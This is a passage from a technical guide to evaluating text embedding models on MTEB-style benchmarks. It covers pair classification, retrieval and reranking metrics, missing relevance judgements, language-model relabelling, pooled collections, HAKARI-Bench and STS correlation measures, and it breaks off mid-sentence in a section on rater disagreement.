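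The highest of the scores from cosine and other similarity measures is always at least as high as the cosine score, by a margin that depends on the model. For example, an older model in PaddleNLP's documentation scored 86.9 with cosine, 88.1 with Euclidean distance and 88.2 with Manhattan distance, so taking the best would have added 1.3 points. These results come from BIOSSES, however, a dataset with graded similarity labels and Spearman correlation as its metric. Like average precision, Spearman correlation depends only on order, so the gap between cosine and Euclidean distance shows that the vectors did not all have length 1.

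Some of the gain from taking the highest of the four APs is due to chance. Suppose all four similarity functions are equally good, each AP has a standard deviation of 1 point from the choice of test pairs, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. The highest AP is then about 0.3 points too high on average. A model with normalised embeddings has only two distinct scores, and the higher one is about 0.2 points too high on average. The difference slightly favours models that do not normalise.

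A bigger drawback for users is that the best function can differ between datasets. A model's average might combine an AP computed with Manhattan distance on tweets and one computed with cosine on support questions, while a deployed system normally uses one function for everything. Anyone who plans to use cosine should compare the models' cosine APs.

"Max_accuracy" is even more generous, since it also uses the best threshold. One of the four tasks that use it, TalemaaderPC, is based on 1,000 Danish idioms, each with one correct and three false definitions. If the task includes all four definitions, an encoder with random similarities can score about 75% with a threshold so high that almost no pair counts as a match.

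### Few datasets and very different negatives

The original English benchmark has only three pair classification datasets. SprintDuplicateQuestions comes from the support community of an American phone company, while TwitterSemEval2015 and TwitterURLCorpus consist of tweets. Tweets therefore account for two thirds of the English pair classification average, and a 3-point gain on one dataset raises that average by 1 point. When Enevoldsen and colleagues selected tasks for MTEB(eng, v2), they kept any task whose removal would have eliminated its whole family, which guarantees only one task per family.

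The data are also less varied than the number of pairs suggests. MTEB's *TwitterSemEval2015 PairClassification* has 16,777 test pairs but only 2,073 different first tweets, so each appears in about eight pairs on average. If an encoder represents one tweet poorly, it may get several pairs wrong.

The best models of 2022 scored almost the same on the three pair classification datasets. GTR-XL, GTR-XXL and ST5-XL averaged 86.13, 86.12 and 86.06, although GTR-XL led ST5-XL by more than 9 points on retrieval. Among the weaker models, GloVe scored 70.9, well ahead of plain BERT's 56.3. GloVe ignores word order, so shared vocabulary must be a strong signal in these datasets.

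A dataset's difficulty depends largely on its negative pairs. In the shop example, the only negative ranked above a duplicate is the pair about cancelling and changing an order. If the cancellation question were paired with a random text about eggs instead, the labels in ranked order would be 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and AP would rise from 0.83 to 1. Random negatives are easy for almost any encoder. PAWS-X, a set of paraphrase pairs in seven languages, is adversarial by design, and the two texts in each negative pair share most of their words. "Flights from Oslo to Rome" and "flights from Rome to Oslo" would be such a pair. FalseFriendsGermanEnglish tests words that look alike in German and English but differ in meaning.

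A user should look for a dataset whose negatives resemble the mistakes that would matter in practice. For merging tickets, these would be pairs of tickets about different problems with the same product. According to MTEB's *New in v2.0*, the package has had descriptive statistics for every task since version 2. These help with checking a dataset's size and repeated texts, but judging the negatives requires reading some of the pairs.

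The larger catalogue also uses a broader definition of a match. Nineteen of its 47 tasks use entailment data, where the label records whether the second text follows from the first. "A dog is asleep" entails "an animal is asleep", but the reverse is false. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so an encoder that embeds both texts in the same way cannot express this difference. The second version of TERRa, a Russian entailment task, uses different prompt types for the two texts, which at least lets a model treat them differently. XStance, which covers political opinions in German, French and Italian, raises a similar difficulty, because a comment against a proposal can be as close to it in topic and wording as a comment in favour. An encoder that scores low on such a task may still be good at finding duplicates.

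## Retrieval and reranking with ranked metrics

Retrieval tasks test whether an encoder can find the relevant documents in a large collection. Each dataset contains queries, documents and relevance judgements, which record the documents that answer each query. An evaluation goes through these steps:

1. Embed every document in the collection.
2. Embed every query, with its prompt if the model uses one.
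3. For each query, compute the cosine similarity with every document and sort the documents from most to least similar.
4. Look up the top documents in the relevance judgements and compute a score for the query.
5. Average the scores over all queries.

Every query counts equally, whether it has one relevant document or 500. The evaluator compares each query with the whole collection, so the score is unaffected by the errors of the approximate indexes that large search systems use to save time.

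In a reranking task, the dataset supplies a short list of candidates for each query, and the encoder only has to sort that list. For one multilingual task, Enevoldsen and colleagues took nine consecutive paragraphs from a Wikipedia article and had GPT-4o write a question about the middle one. The encoder should rank that paragraph above the other eight. A random order would score 0.31 on the main metric, mean average precision, but close to zero if there were 100,000 documents to rank.

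Reranking scores tend to lie closer together than retrieval scores. In the 2022 results of Muennighoff and colleagues, included here as history, the models' averages ranged from 41.4 to 59.4 on reranking and from 7.9 to 50.3 on retrieval. BERT scored only half as high as GloVe on retrieval but about the same on reranking (43.4 and 43.3). An encoder that can sort ten candidates may still fail to find them among a million documents.

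### Scoring one ranked list

Suppose a customer asks "Where is my parcel?" and two of a shop's help pages answer the question. An encoder returns these four pages first:

| Rank | Help page | Relevant | Credit in DCG | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Track your delivery | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Delivery prices | 0 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Send a parcel back | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 4 | Late and missing parcels | 1 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

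Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) adds up the relevance of the first k documents and gives less credit to lower ranks. The normalised version, nDCG, divides this by the DCG of the best possible order, called the ideal DCG or IDCG:

$$\mathrm{DCG@}k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad \mathrm{nDCG@}k=\frac{\mathrm{DCG@}k}{\mathrm{IDCG@}k}$$

Here rel_i is the relevance of the document at rank i. The example has a DCG of 1 + 0.43 = 1.43. The best order would put the two relevant pages at ranks 1 and 2, for a DCG of 1 + 0.63 = 1.63. So nDCG@10 is 1.43/1.63 = 0.88.

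Some datasets grade relevance, for instance with 2 for "highly relevant" and 1 for "relevant". In the formula above, a highly relevant document earns twice the credit of a relevant one at the same rank. Other software replaces rel_i with 2^rel_i − 1, which gives it three times the credit, so scores on graded data are comparable only if they use the same formula.

Average precision works as in pair classification, but on one query's list. With R relevant documents at ranks r₁, r₂ and so on, it is

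$$\mathrm{AP}=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{j=1}^{R}\frac{j}{r_j}$$

In the example, that is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. The mean over all queries is the mean average precision (MAP).

The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant document, so it is 1 in the example. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of this value over the queries. Recall@k is the share of the relevant documents that appear in the first k results. In the example, recall@3 is 0.5 and recall@10 is 1.

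### Choosing a metric

These metrics can disagree about which of two rankings is better. The table scores three encoders on a query with two relevant documents:

| Ranks of the relevant documents | nDCG@10 | AP | Reciprocal rank | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 1 and 11 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.5 |

The second encoder scores higher than the third on nDCG@10 and recall@10 but lower on the other two metrics. The document at rank 11 adds nothing to nDCG@10 but still contributes to average precision.

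MRR suits a user who wants one right answer and stops reading once they find it. Recall@k suits the first stage of a pipeline, when a reranker or language model will then read all k documents and their order hardly matters. MAP suits someone who has to find every relevant document, such as a patent examiner. MTEB's main metric for retrieval, nDCG@10, is a reasonable compromise for someone who looks through the first page of results.

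Scores also depend on how many documents are relevant to each query. If a query has 500 relevant documents, recall@10 cannot exceed 0.02, but nDCG@10 can still reach 1 because the ideal ranking is also cut off at ten. If every query has only one relevant document, MAP and MRR are identical. Even then, metrics averaged over queries can disagree about which encoder is better. Suppose one encoder ranks the relevant document first for half the queries and misses the top ten for the rest, while another always ranks it third. Both have an nDCG@10 of 0.5, but the first has the higher MRR (about 0.5 against 0.33) and the second has twice the recall@10.

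It is unclear how often such conflicts change the order of real encoders, and there seems to be no published count for MTEB. But anyone can check a particular pair of models, because the MTEB package computes nDCG, MRR, MAP, precision and recall at several values of k. The leaderboard's order may not hold for recall@100, so a developer who needs that metric is better off comparing models on it directly.

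### Missing relevance judgements

All these metrics depend on knowing which documents are relevant. According to *Bootstrapped nDCG Estimation in the Presence of Unjudged Documents* (2023), researchers in the Cranfield experiments of the 1960s judged all 315,000 pairs of 225 queries and 1,400 documents. That is impossible for a modern collection, so the organisers of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, use pooling. They collect rankings from several systems, have people judge the top documents of each, and count all other documents as non-relevant.

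When a benchmark counts unjudged documents as irrelevant, an encoder loses points for finding a relevant document that nobody judged. Suppose it ranks such a document first and the only judged relevant document second. Its nDCG@10 is 1/log₂3 = 0.63, although both documents are relevant and the ranking should score 1.

An evaluator could remove unjudged documents from the ranking before scoring it. The judged document would then move up to rank 1, giving a score of 1. But if the unjudged document were irrelevant, the correct score would be 0.63. The difference between the two scores shows how much the result depends on the missing judgement. Hole@10, the share of unjudged documents among the first ten results, indicates how common the problem is.

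Touché 2020, a BEIR dataset for finding arguments on debated questions, shows how incomplete relevance judgments can be. Its 49 queries and 382,545 arguments form 18.7 million possible pairs, of which the organisers judged 2,214. They chose these pairs by pooling the top five results from 12 submitted rankings, and most of the participants had used keyword search. Neural models had always scored lower on this dataset than BM25, a standard formula that scores documents by the query words they contain.

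Thakur, Kamalloo and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models on the Touché 2020 Argument Retrieval*, tested whether the data were to blame. They first removed the arguments' titles and all arguments shorter than 20 words, many of which were debating-site remarks such as "Pass". Then they hired annotators with debating experience to judge every unjudged document in the top ten of six systems. This took 1,064 new judgements, and 827 of them were "relevant" or "highly relevant". The models are from before 2025, so their scores are of historical interest:

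| System | Hole@10, original | nDCG@10, original | nDCG@10, short texts removed | nDCG@10, gaps also filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 61.6% | 0.367 | 0.467 | 0.785 |
| CITADEL+ | 60.2% | 0.339 | 0.362 | 0.703 |
| SPLADEv2 | 66.3% | 0.272 | 0.326 | 0.679 |
| DRAGON+ | 69.2% | 0.249 | 0.340 | 0.718 |
| Contriever | 71.4% | 0.205 | 0.303 | 0.650 |
| TAS-B | 77.8% | 0.162 | 0.306 | 0.682 |

DRAGON+, Contriever and TAS-B encode each text as a single vector. CITADEL+ keeps a vector for each token, and SPLADEv2 assigns weights to words in a vocabulary.

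BM25 remained first, so missing judgements were not the main reason for its lead, but they did put the neural models at a disadvantage. Filling the gaps raised BM25's score by 0.32 and the others' by 0.34 to 0.38, which cut BM25's lead over the best neural model from 0.105 to 0.067. Below BM25, TAS-B rose from last place to fourth, and DRAGON+ overtook CITADEL+. Across all six systems, the rankings from the original and the final data have a Spearman correlation of only 0.6.

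The encoders' other problem, ranking short texts too highly, was real. In the original data, 52% of TAS-B's top ten results were short texts not judged relevant, compared with 0.8% for BM25. For example, an entry titled "Social Security R.I.B Should be Privatized" matches the query about privatising social security almost word for word, but its whole text is "Pass", which makes no argument.

The final scores are also uncertain. The annotators agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), and 49 queries are a small sample. The new judgements also cover only the results of these six systems, so a later encoder can again return documents that nobody has judged.

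Gaps in the judgements are smaller on datasets with more judgements per query, but they can still affect scores. On TREC-COVID, a collection of papers about the pandemic, 22.4% of the top ten results from ANCE, an older encoder, had no judgement. Judging them raised its nDCG@10 from 0.652 to 0.735, according to *Bootstrapped nDCG Estimation in the Presence of Unjudged Documents*.

### Relabelling with language models

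Human judgements are expensive, so recent projects use language models to add missing ones. *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026) relabelled MS MARCO, Natural Questions (NQ) and five question-answering datasets, using a debate among several language-model agents and about $506 of human labelling. The 116,622 new labels included 29,824 for relevant passages that the original annotators had missed, more than four times the 6,976 they had marked.

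A simple calculation shows what this does to scores. Suppose a query has five relevant passages and only one of them has a label. An encoder that puts all five at the top, in random order, has an average nDCG@10 of

$$\frac{1+0.63+0.50+0.43+0.39}{5}\approx 0.59$$

and an average reciprocal rank of 0.46. Its recall@10 is 1, so recall at a generous cut-off is the safest of the three when the judgements are sparse. The same passages would cost a worse encoder less, because it would rank fewer of them above the labelled one.

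Missing labels therefore tend to hide the progress of good retrievers. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) examined this in conversational question answering, using the language model phi-4 to recheck cases in which a retriever seemed to have found nothing relevant. Phi-4 found the answer in the retrieved documents in 28% of these cases for BM25 and 72% for a hybrid retriever. Correcting for phi-4's leniency lowered these figures only to 25% and 70%.

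A second model, Qwen3-4B, then tried to answer the questions from the documents. It answered correctly in 62 to 67% of the cases that phi-4 had classified as label gaps and in 23 to 30% of the other misses. Without the documents, it answered correctly in only 1% of the label-gap cases, so its correct answers in those cases depended on the documents. This test did not include the hybrid retriever, where the supposed gaps were most common.

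Automatic judges have weaknesses that matter for close comparisons. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) reviews evidence that system rankings based on language-model labels correlate with those based on human labels, but agree only weakly on the top systems. Human assessors also apply stricter criteria than language models do. When a model judges several documents in one batch, its earlier verdicts can influence its later ones. In *HUME* (2025), people did clearly better than the best language models on reranking tasks, even though people agreed well with each other on those tasks.

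The model that labels documents for relevance may also be related to the systems being evaluated. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) warns of bias and circularity when evaluators use rerankers to produce labels. An encoder trained on a reranker's scores can score higher by reproducing that reranker's errors if the same reranker labels the test documents.

Agreement between two language models is limited evidence that their relevance judgments are correct. For a medical collection, *mamabench and mamaretrieval* (2026) compared its automatic judge with Claude Opus 4.7 on 62 pairs. The two agreed on 59 when any useful content counted as relevant and on 53 when only a complete answer did. The paper acknowledges that neither model is a clinician, and it treats the relative order of retrievers as more reliable than individual scores.

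When comparing two encoders, people can often judge the retrieved documents that lack relevance labels. With 50 queries and ten results from each encoder, there are at most 1,000 query-document pairs to judge, and fewer if the encoders return some of the same documents. Thakur and colleagues needed 10 to 15 hours to annotate about 1,000 pairs.

### Smaller collections with hard negatives

Embedding the documents is the main cost of a retrieval task, because a collection can contain millions of them while there are only a few thousand queries. Enevoldsen and colleagues reduced the collections as follows:

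1. If a dataset has more than 1,000 queries, draw 1,000 at random.
2. Rank the full collection for each query with three models: BM25, multilingual-e5-large and e5-mistral-7b-instruct.
3. Keep the top 250 documents per query from the pooled results.
4. Merge these documents into one collection.

The largest datasets shrank from over 5 million documents to at most 250,000. A random sample of the same size would be much easier to search, because it would omit most of the hard negatives, which are irrelevant documents that models tend to rank high.

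The choice of 250 documents per query came from a test with seven models on two datasets: NQ, which has one labelled passage per query, and TREC-COVID, which has more than 500 relevant documents per query. The test used 2, 5, 10, 50, 100 and 500 documents per query, as well as the full collection. On NQ, the ranking of the models stayed the same even with only the relevant passage and one hard negative per query, though the scores became very high. On TREC-COVID, the ranking became unstable at 100 documents per query and kept changing as the number fell.

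The number of relevant documents per query may explain the difference. When a query has one relevant passage, the score depends only on how many wrong passages rank above it, and the small collection includes the highest-ranked wrong passages first. When a query has 500 relevant documents, keeping only the top 100 probably leaves many relevant documents and few hard negatives, which removes much of what separated the models.

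The evidence for 250 is limited. The team tested 100 and 500 but nothing in between, and the model ranking on TREC-COVID was already unstable at 100. The hard negatives in the test came from a single model, e5-large-v2, rather than the three used to build the final collections. The seven models also ranged from Contriever to NV-Embed, which was among the best at the time, so the rankings were more likely to agree, as in the test of the faster clustering protocol. The method probably preserves broad rankings, but tests on two datasets cannot establish that for every retrieval task in the benchmark.

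### Which models a pool favours

Pools of judgements and pools of documents bias scores in opposite directions. People build a judgement pool by judging the top results of certain systems, so the pool favours those systems. Relevant documents that only other systems find go unjudged and count as errors.

A document pool can favour models that were not used to build it. Suppose model P is used to build the pool and model O is not. For some query, each model ranks a different wrong document first and the right one second, so both have an nDCG@10 of 0.63 on the full collection. The pool includes P's wrong document because P ranked it high. If P ranked O's wrong document 3,000th for this query and no other query adds it to the pool, the pool omits it. When the models are scored on the pool, the right document moves up to first in O's ranking, so O scores 1 while P still scores 0.63.

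The benchmark also ranks two of the three systems used to build the pool, multilingual-e5-large and e5-mistral-7b-instruct. Their scores may therefore be slightly too low relative to encoders that make different mistakes. The top public model, multilingual-e5-large-instruct, is closely related to multilingual-e5-large and probably shares many of its errors, so the pool is unlikely to explain its win.

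Enevoldsen and colleagues did not measure this bias, but their NQ test suggests it was too small to reorder the models. The model that supplied the hard negatives, e5-large-v2, was one of the seven tested, and it kept its rank even with one hard negative per query. A direct test would remove the documents that only one of the pool-building models contributed and check whether that model's score rises relative to the others. Building the pool with several dissimilar models also reduces the bias, because the pool is then more likely to include the hard negatives of a model that did not help build it.

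### Does size or similarity make a collection hard?

Studies that vary the size of a collection reach different conclusions. *FormBench* (2026), a benchmark of patents on chemical formulations and similar mixtures, tested ten models with between 23,000 and 749,000 irrelevant passages. These are three of them:

| Model | nDCG@10, 23,000 irrelevant passages | nDCG@10, 749,000 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
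| Qwen3, fine-tuned on the patents | 0.746 | 0.512 | 31% |
| Qwen3, original | 0.518 | 0.285 | 45% |
| OpenAI-3-large | 0.497 | 0.235 | 53% |

Every model's score fell as the collection grew, but at different rates. OpenAI's model was 2 points behind the original Qwen3 on the smallest collection and 5 points behind on the largest. Another commercial model, Voyage-3.5, fell from 0.341 to 0.063. The paper's explanation is that recognising the general subject is enough to find the right document in a small collection, while a large one contains many similar but wrong documents from the same field.

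*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a benchmark for research agents, found a smaller effect when it enlarged its collection of about 100,000 documents tenfold with general web pages. Two neural retrievers scored lower and BM25 scored higher, but the conclusions about which retriever was better stayed the same. Some of the drop may be artificial, because nobody had judged the new pages, so any useful ones counted as errors.

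The disagreement may come from the different kinds of documents added. A random web page seldom competes with the answer to a specific question, but another patent on a similar mixture does. This supports keeping hard negatives when shrinking a collection, and it means a company with a million similar documents should test on a large share of them. *Corpus Subsampling* (Fröbe, Parry and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating how well neural models do on large collections by selecting documents from the top results of retrieval systems, the same general approach the multilingual benchmark uses.

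### HAKARI-Bench

A more drastic reduction in dataset size still preserves most of the model ranking. *HAKARI-Bench* (Tateno, June 2026) reports results for 55 models on 551 retrieval tasks in 43 languages, with about 50 to 200 queries and 1,000 to 10,000 documents per task. Some of the small datasets already existed. For the others, Tateno drew up to 200 queries, kept all their relevant documents, added documents explicitly labelled as irrelevant, and filled the remaining places with documents in the order of the original file. Many of these newly built datasets therefore contain few hard negatives, unlike the pooled collections.

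Tateno compared the resulting model rankings with those from three larger benchmarks:

| Larger benchmark | Models | Tasks | Spearman correlation | 95% interval | Largest change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval in the multilingual benchmark | 24 | 18 | 0.975 | 0.915 to 0.995 | 4 |
| Retrieval in MTEB(eng, v2) | 18 | 10 | 0.983 | 0.912 to 0.998 | 2 |
| BEIR, English | 19 | 13 | 0.973 | 0.882 to 0.997 | 3 |

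The intervals, computed from 10,000 resamples of the models, show how much each correlation depends on the 18 to 24 models in the comparison. They don't measure how much it depends on the choice of queries and documents. Only the BEIR comparison uses full collections. Some collections in the other two benchmarks had already been reduced, so those rows partly compare small collections with smaller ones. BEIR also has the widest interval.

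These models also cover a wide range: on the ten tasks from MTEB(eng, v2), their official averages run from 28.8 to 61.8. Tateno's published ranks make it possible to compute the correlation for the leading models alone:

| Models included | Multilingual benchmark | MTEB(eng, v2) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.975 | 0.983 |
| Top ten | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Top five | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Five models are too few for a reliable correlation, but judging by the multilingual column, the small datasets seem better at separating good models from mediocre ones than at ranking the top models. Tateno advises against ranking one model above another when their overall averages differ by less than 1 point.

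Scores from the small and official versions are not interchangeable. Average scores on the small versions were about 7 points lower than on the multilingual benchmark and about 7 points higher than on MTEB(eng, v2). On FEVER, the models' scores ranged from 27.5 to 92.9 in the official version and from 74.1 to 99.1 in the small one. On Belebele, which covers 122 languages, the average fell from 64.2 in the official version to 17.1 in the small one, because the small version merges several languages into one collection, while in the official version each language is searched separately.

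Such a benchmark is mainly useful during development, when someone may want to test 20 versions of a model in a week. The full collections are still needed to make the final choice between close candidates. HAKARI-Bench leaves out commercial models, and nearly all its models have about 1 billion parameters or fewer, so the correlations may not hold for larger ones.

### Reranking a shared candidate list

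HAKARI-Bench also supplies a list of about 100 candidates for every query, so that encoders and dedicated rerankers can sort the same documents. To build it, Tateno takes the top 500 documents from BM25 and from one fixed encoder and gives each document the score

$$\sum\frac{1}{100+\text{rank}}$$

over the two rankings. A document that both rank tenth scores 2/110 = 0.0182, and one that BM25 ranks first and the encoder fiftieth scores 1/101 + 1/150 = 0.0166, so the first document is higher on the list. If the top 100 contain no relevant document, Tateno adds one at the end.

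Adding relevant documents to the candidate lists ensures that every query tests the reranker, but it also makes the task easier than a real search, where a reranker can't recover a document that the first stage missed. The lists contain about 87% of the relevant documents on average, and without the addition some queries would have none. If the first stage missed the only relevant document for 10% of a system's queries, even a perfect reranker could not get an nDCG@10 above 0.90. A developer should therefore check the first stage's recall@100 as well as the reranking score.

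The same encoder scores an average of 1.9 points higher on these lists than on the whole collection. The gain must come from irrelevant documents that the lists leave out, because the encoder ranks any two documents in the same order in both settings. Tateno attributes the gain mainly to relevant documents that BM25 contributes, but a search of the whole collection already includes those documents. Reranking and retrieval scores are therefore not directly comparable, even for one encoder on the same queries.

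Rerankers did not always beat encoders at this task. Tateno tested 11 rerankers, most of them cross-encoders, which are slower because they process the query and document together. Over all 551 tasks, only Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B (68.0) scored higher than the best encoder, jina-embeddings-v5-text-small (65.5). On short English queries and documents, ettin-reranker-400m, a cross-encoder trained for English, scored highest with 70.2, compared with 68.6 for the Jina model. Over all the tasks, which include code, long documents and many other languages, ettin-reranker-400m scored 60.8. A cross-encoder can thus justify its extra computation on texts like those it was trained on but fail to do so on others.

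## Semantic textual similarity by rank correlation

Semantic textual similarity (STS) tasks test whether an encoder's similarity scores agree with people's judgements of how close two sentences are in meaning. The human ratings are graded, unlike the binary labels in pair classification. The evaluation involves no training. The evaluator embeds both sentences of each pair, computes their cosine similarity, and correlates these similarities with the human ratings over the whole dataset.

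### How people rate the pairs

The SemEval workshops, which supply most of MTEB's English STS data, used a scale from 0 to 5. The definitions in this table follow Agirre, Banea and colleagues (2016), in *SemEval-2016 Task 1*, and the examples come from the imaginary shop of the earlier sections:

| Rating | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The same meaning | "Where is my parcel?" / "Where is my package?" |
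| 4 | Only unimportant details differ | "My shoes finally came today." / "My shoes came today." |
| 3 | Roughly the same, but something important differs or is missing | "My shoes came today with a torn sole." / "My shoes came today." |
| 2 | Different meanings with some shared details | "I sent the shoes back on Monday." / "I bought the shoes on Monday." |
| 1 | Only the topic is the same | "My shoes are too small." / "Do you sell shoe polish?" |
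| 0 | Unrelated | "Where is my parcel?" / "How long do I boil an egg?" |

Agirre and colleagues paid crowd workers one dollar for every 20 pairs and collected five ratings per pair. They dropped workers whose ratings correlated below 0.80 with the consensus of the others, and used the median of the remaining ratings. A year later, Cer, Diab and colleagues (2017), in *SemEval-2017 Task 1*, used the mean of all five instead. For ratings of 5, 4, 4, 3 and 1, the median is 4 and the mean is 3.4. BIOSSES, a biomedical dataset of 100 pairs, averages the ratings of five experts on a scale from 0 to 4, according to *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain*. The different scale doesn't matter, because correlation doesn't depend on the units of either variable.

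### Pearson and Spearman correlation

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points of a scatter plot follow a straight line. For cosines x and ratings y, it is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

It runs from −1 to 1. The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it depends only on order. If no values are tied, it simplifies to

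$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d_i is the difference between a pair's two ranks and n is the number of pairs. MTEB multiplies the result by 100.

In this example, the model swaps the top two of five pairs:

| Pair | Mean rating | Cosine | Rank by rating | Rank by cosine | Squeezed cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8 | 0.90 | 1 | 2 | 0.89 |
| B | 4.0 | 0.95 | 2 | 1 | 0.90 |
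| C | 3.0 | 0.70 | 3 | 3 | 0.84 |
| D | 1.6 | 0.40 | 4 | 4 | 0.77 |
| E | 0.2 | 0.10 | 5 | 5 | 0.70 |

The squared rank differences add up to 2, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The Pearson correlation is higher, at 0.98, because the cosines of A and B are only 0.05 apart. In the Spearman calculation, swapping two neighbours shifts each by one full rank, whatever the size of the gap between them.

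Pearson correlation is sensitive to outliers and curved relationships. *Task-Oriented Intrinsic Evaluation of Semantic Textual Similarity* (Reimers, Beyer and Gurevych, 2016) illustrates this with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that all have a Pearson correlation of 0.816. Their Spearman correlations are 0.82 for a noisy line, 0.69 for a smooth curve, 0.99 for a perfect line with one outlier, and 0.50 for a set with no relationship apart from one extreme point.

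SemEval ranked its participants by Pearson correlation, while MTEB's main metric for STS is Spearman, so SemEval results are not comparable with MTEB scores. When Reimers and colleagues reranked the 88 systems of the 2012 competition by Spearman, the systems moved by 6.6 places on average, and one moved by 21.

### What a correlation hides from someone who needs a threshold

The last column of the table shows the cosines rescaled to the range from 0.7 to 0.9. Their order is the same, so the Spearman correlation is still 0.9. The Pearson correlation doesn't change either, because the rescaling is linear. A nonlinear rescaling that kept the order would change Pearson but not Spearman.

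Suppose the shop wants to merge pairs with a rating of 4 or more. Any threshold between 0.70 and 0.90 works with the original cosines, but only one between 0.84 and 0.89 works with the squeezed ones. A threshold of 0.6 taken from another model's documentation would accept three pairs with the original cosines and all five with the squeezed ones, including the nearly unrelated pair E. Setting a new threshold on labelled pairs would restore the original decisions, but the correlation doesn't show where to set it or how wide the range of working thresholds is.

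*Studying Disinformation Narratives on Social Media with LLMs and Semantic Similarity* (2025) reports a similarity model that had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with human ratings on 1,500 pairs. The model still tended to overestimate similarity, especially for pairs that people considered dissimilar, which a similarity threshold has to exclude.

### Matching the measure to the use

Both correlations cover the whole range of ratings. If the model had swapped D and E instead of A and B, the Spearman correlation would also have been 0.9, although someone searching for the closest match would notice only the swap at the top.

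Reimers and colleagues therefore argue that the measure should depend on the intended use. They suggest Pearson for a program that uses the similarity value itself, Spearman or nDCG for ranking a whole set of texts, and nDCG@k for finding the few most similar ones. For classifying pairs, they suggest combining two F1 scores, one for pairs rated below 1.5 and one for pairs rated above 3.5.

To test how well each measure predicts practical results, they ran 14 similarity systems on three tasks: classifying how heavily a student's answer reuses a Wikipedia article, deciding whether two newspaper articles are related, and finding a related article in a collection. They then correlated the systems' order on each task with their order on the 2012 STS data:

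| Measure on the STS data | Text reuse | Related or not | Finding an article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | −0.33 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Spearman | −0.34 | 0.17 | −0.04 |
| nDCG, average for the top 3, 5 and 10 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Combined F1 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.61 |

Neither Pearson nor Spearman correlation predicted which system would do well on the three practical tasks. Results on those tasks predicted each other much better, with correlations from 0.70 to 0.91.

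With only 14 systems, a correlation of 0.3 in either direction can easily arise by chance, so the negative values mean little. The correlation of 0.72 is stronger evidence, though it is one of the best results among 16 measures. The systems also predate modern encoders. The experiment does not fully support the specific recommendations either. Reimers and colleagues recommend nDCG@k for finding a related article, but the combined F1 predicted performance on that task better. Their general argument for matching the measure to the use is more convincing than their specific recommendations.

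EvalRank, a later alternative, turns STS data into a search problem. In *Just Rank*, Wang, Kuo and Li (2022) took the quarter of pairs with the highest ratings from two datasets and pooled about 25,000 sentences. For each sentence in a top pair, the evaluator ranks all the others by cosine similarity and records the partner's rank. The scores are the mean reciprocal rank and Hits@k, the share of partners in the first k places. If three partners rank 1st, 2nd and 10th, the mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.53 and Hits@3 is 0.67.

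This ignores the order of dissimilar pairs, which Wang and colleagues consider irrelevant to most applications. They had found that whitening, which spreads embeddings evenly across directions, raised STS scores mainly by improving the order of the less similar pairs and often failed to help on other tasks. In their tests on word embeddings, the mean reciprocal rank predicted results on eight of ten other tasks better than any of nine word-similarity datasets did. The two exceptions were paraphrase detection and entailment, which also compare pairs of sentences. However, EvalRank assumes that a sentence has no other close match in the pool. If it has one, the encoder loses credit for finding it, as happens in retrieval when relevance judgements are missing.

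### How uncertain a correlation is

A correlation has an asymmetric margin of error, because it cannot exceed 1. The usual solution is to transform it, compute the interval on the new scale and transform the ends back:

$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad \mathrm{SE}(z)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For a correlation of 0.85 on the 100 pairs of BIOSSES, z is 1.256 and its standard error is 1/√97 = 0.102. The 95% interval for z is 1.057 to 1.455, which corresponds to correlations of 0.78 to 0.90. This standard error is for Pearson correlations. A common correction for Spearman multiplies it by √(1 + r²/2), which widens the interval slightly, to 0.77 to 0.90.

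Larger datasets give much narrower intervals. The STS Benchmark, which Cer and colleagues compiled from the English SemEval data of 2012 to 2017, has 1,379 test pairs. *Protocol for a reproducible experimental survey on biomedical sentence similarity* lists 1,068 rated pairs for MedSTS, a clinical dataset.

| Dataset | Pairs | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| BIOSSES | 100 | 0.78 to 0.90 |
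| SemEval 2017, English | 250 | 0.81 to 0.88 |
| MedSTS | 1,068 | 0.83 to 0.87 |
| STS Benchmark, test set | 1,379 | 0.83 to 0.86 |

BIOSSES nevertheless counts as much as the STS Benchmark in the STS average of MTEB(eng, v1). The standard error of a BIOSSES score is about 2.8 points on MTEB's scale, which adds about 0.3 points of uncertainty to an average over ten datasets. BIOSSES is also the most sensitive of these datasets to wording. In *PTEB*, Frank and Afli (2025) had a language model paraphrase the texts six times. The standard deviations of five encoders' scores were 1.0 to 2.2 points on BIOSSES and under 0.1 on SICK-R, a much larger dataset.

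### Disagreement between raters

Even a perfect model can't reach a correlation of 1 if the ratings contain errors. Suppose k people rate each pair, their errors are independent, and any two of them have a correlation of r with each other. The highest correlation a model can be expected to reach with their average is then

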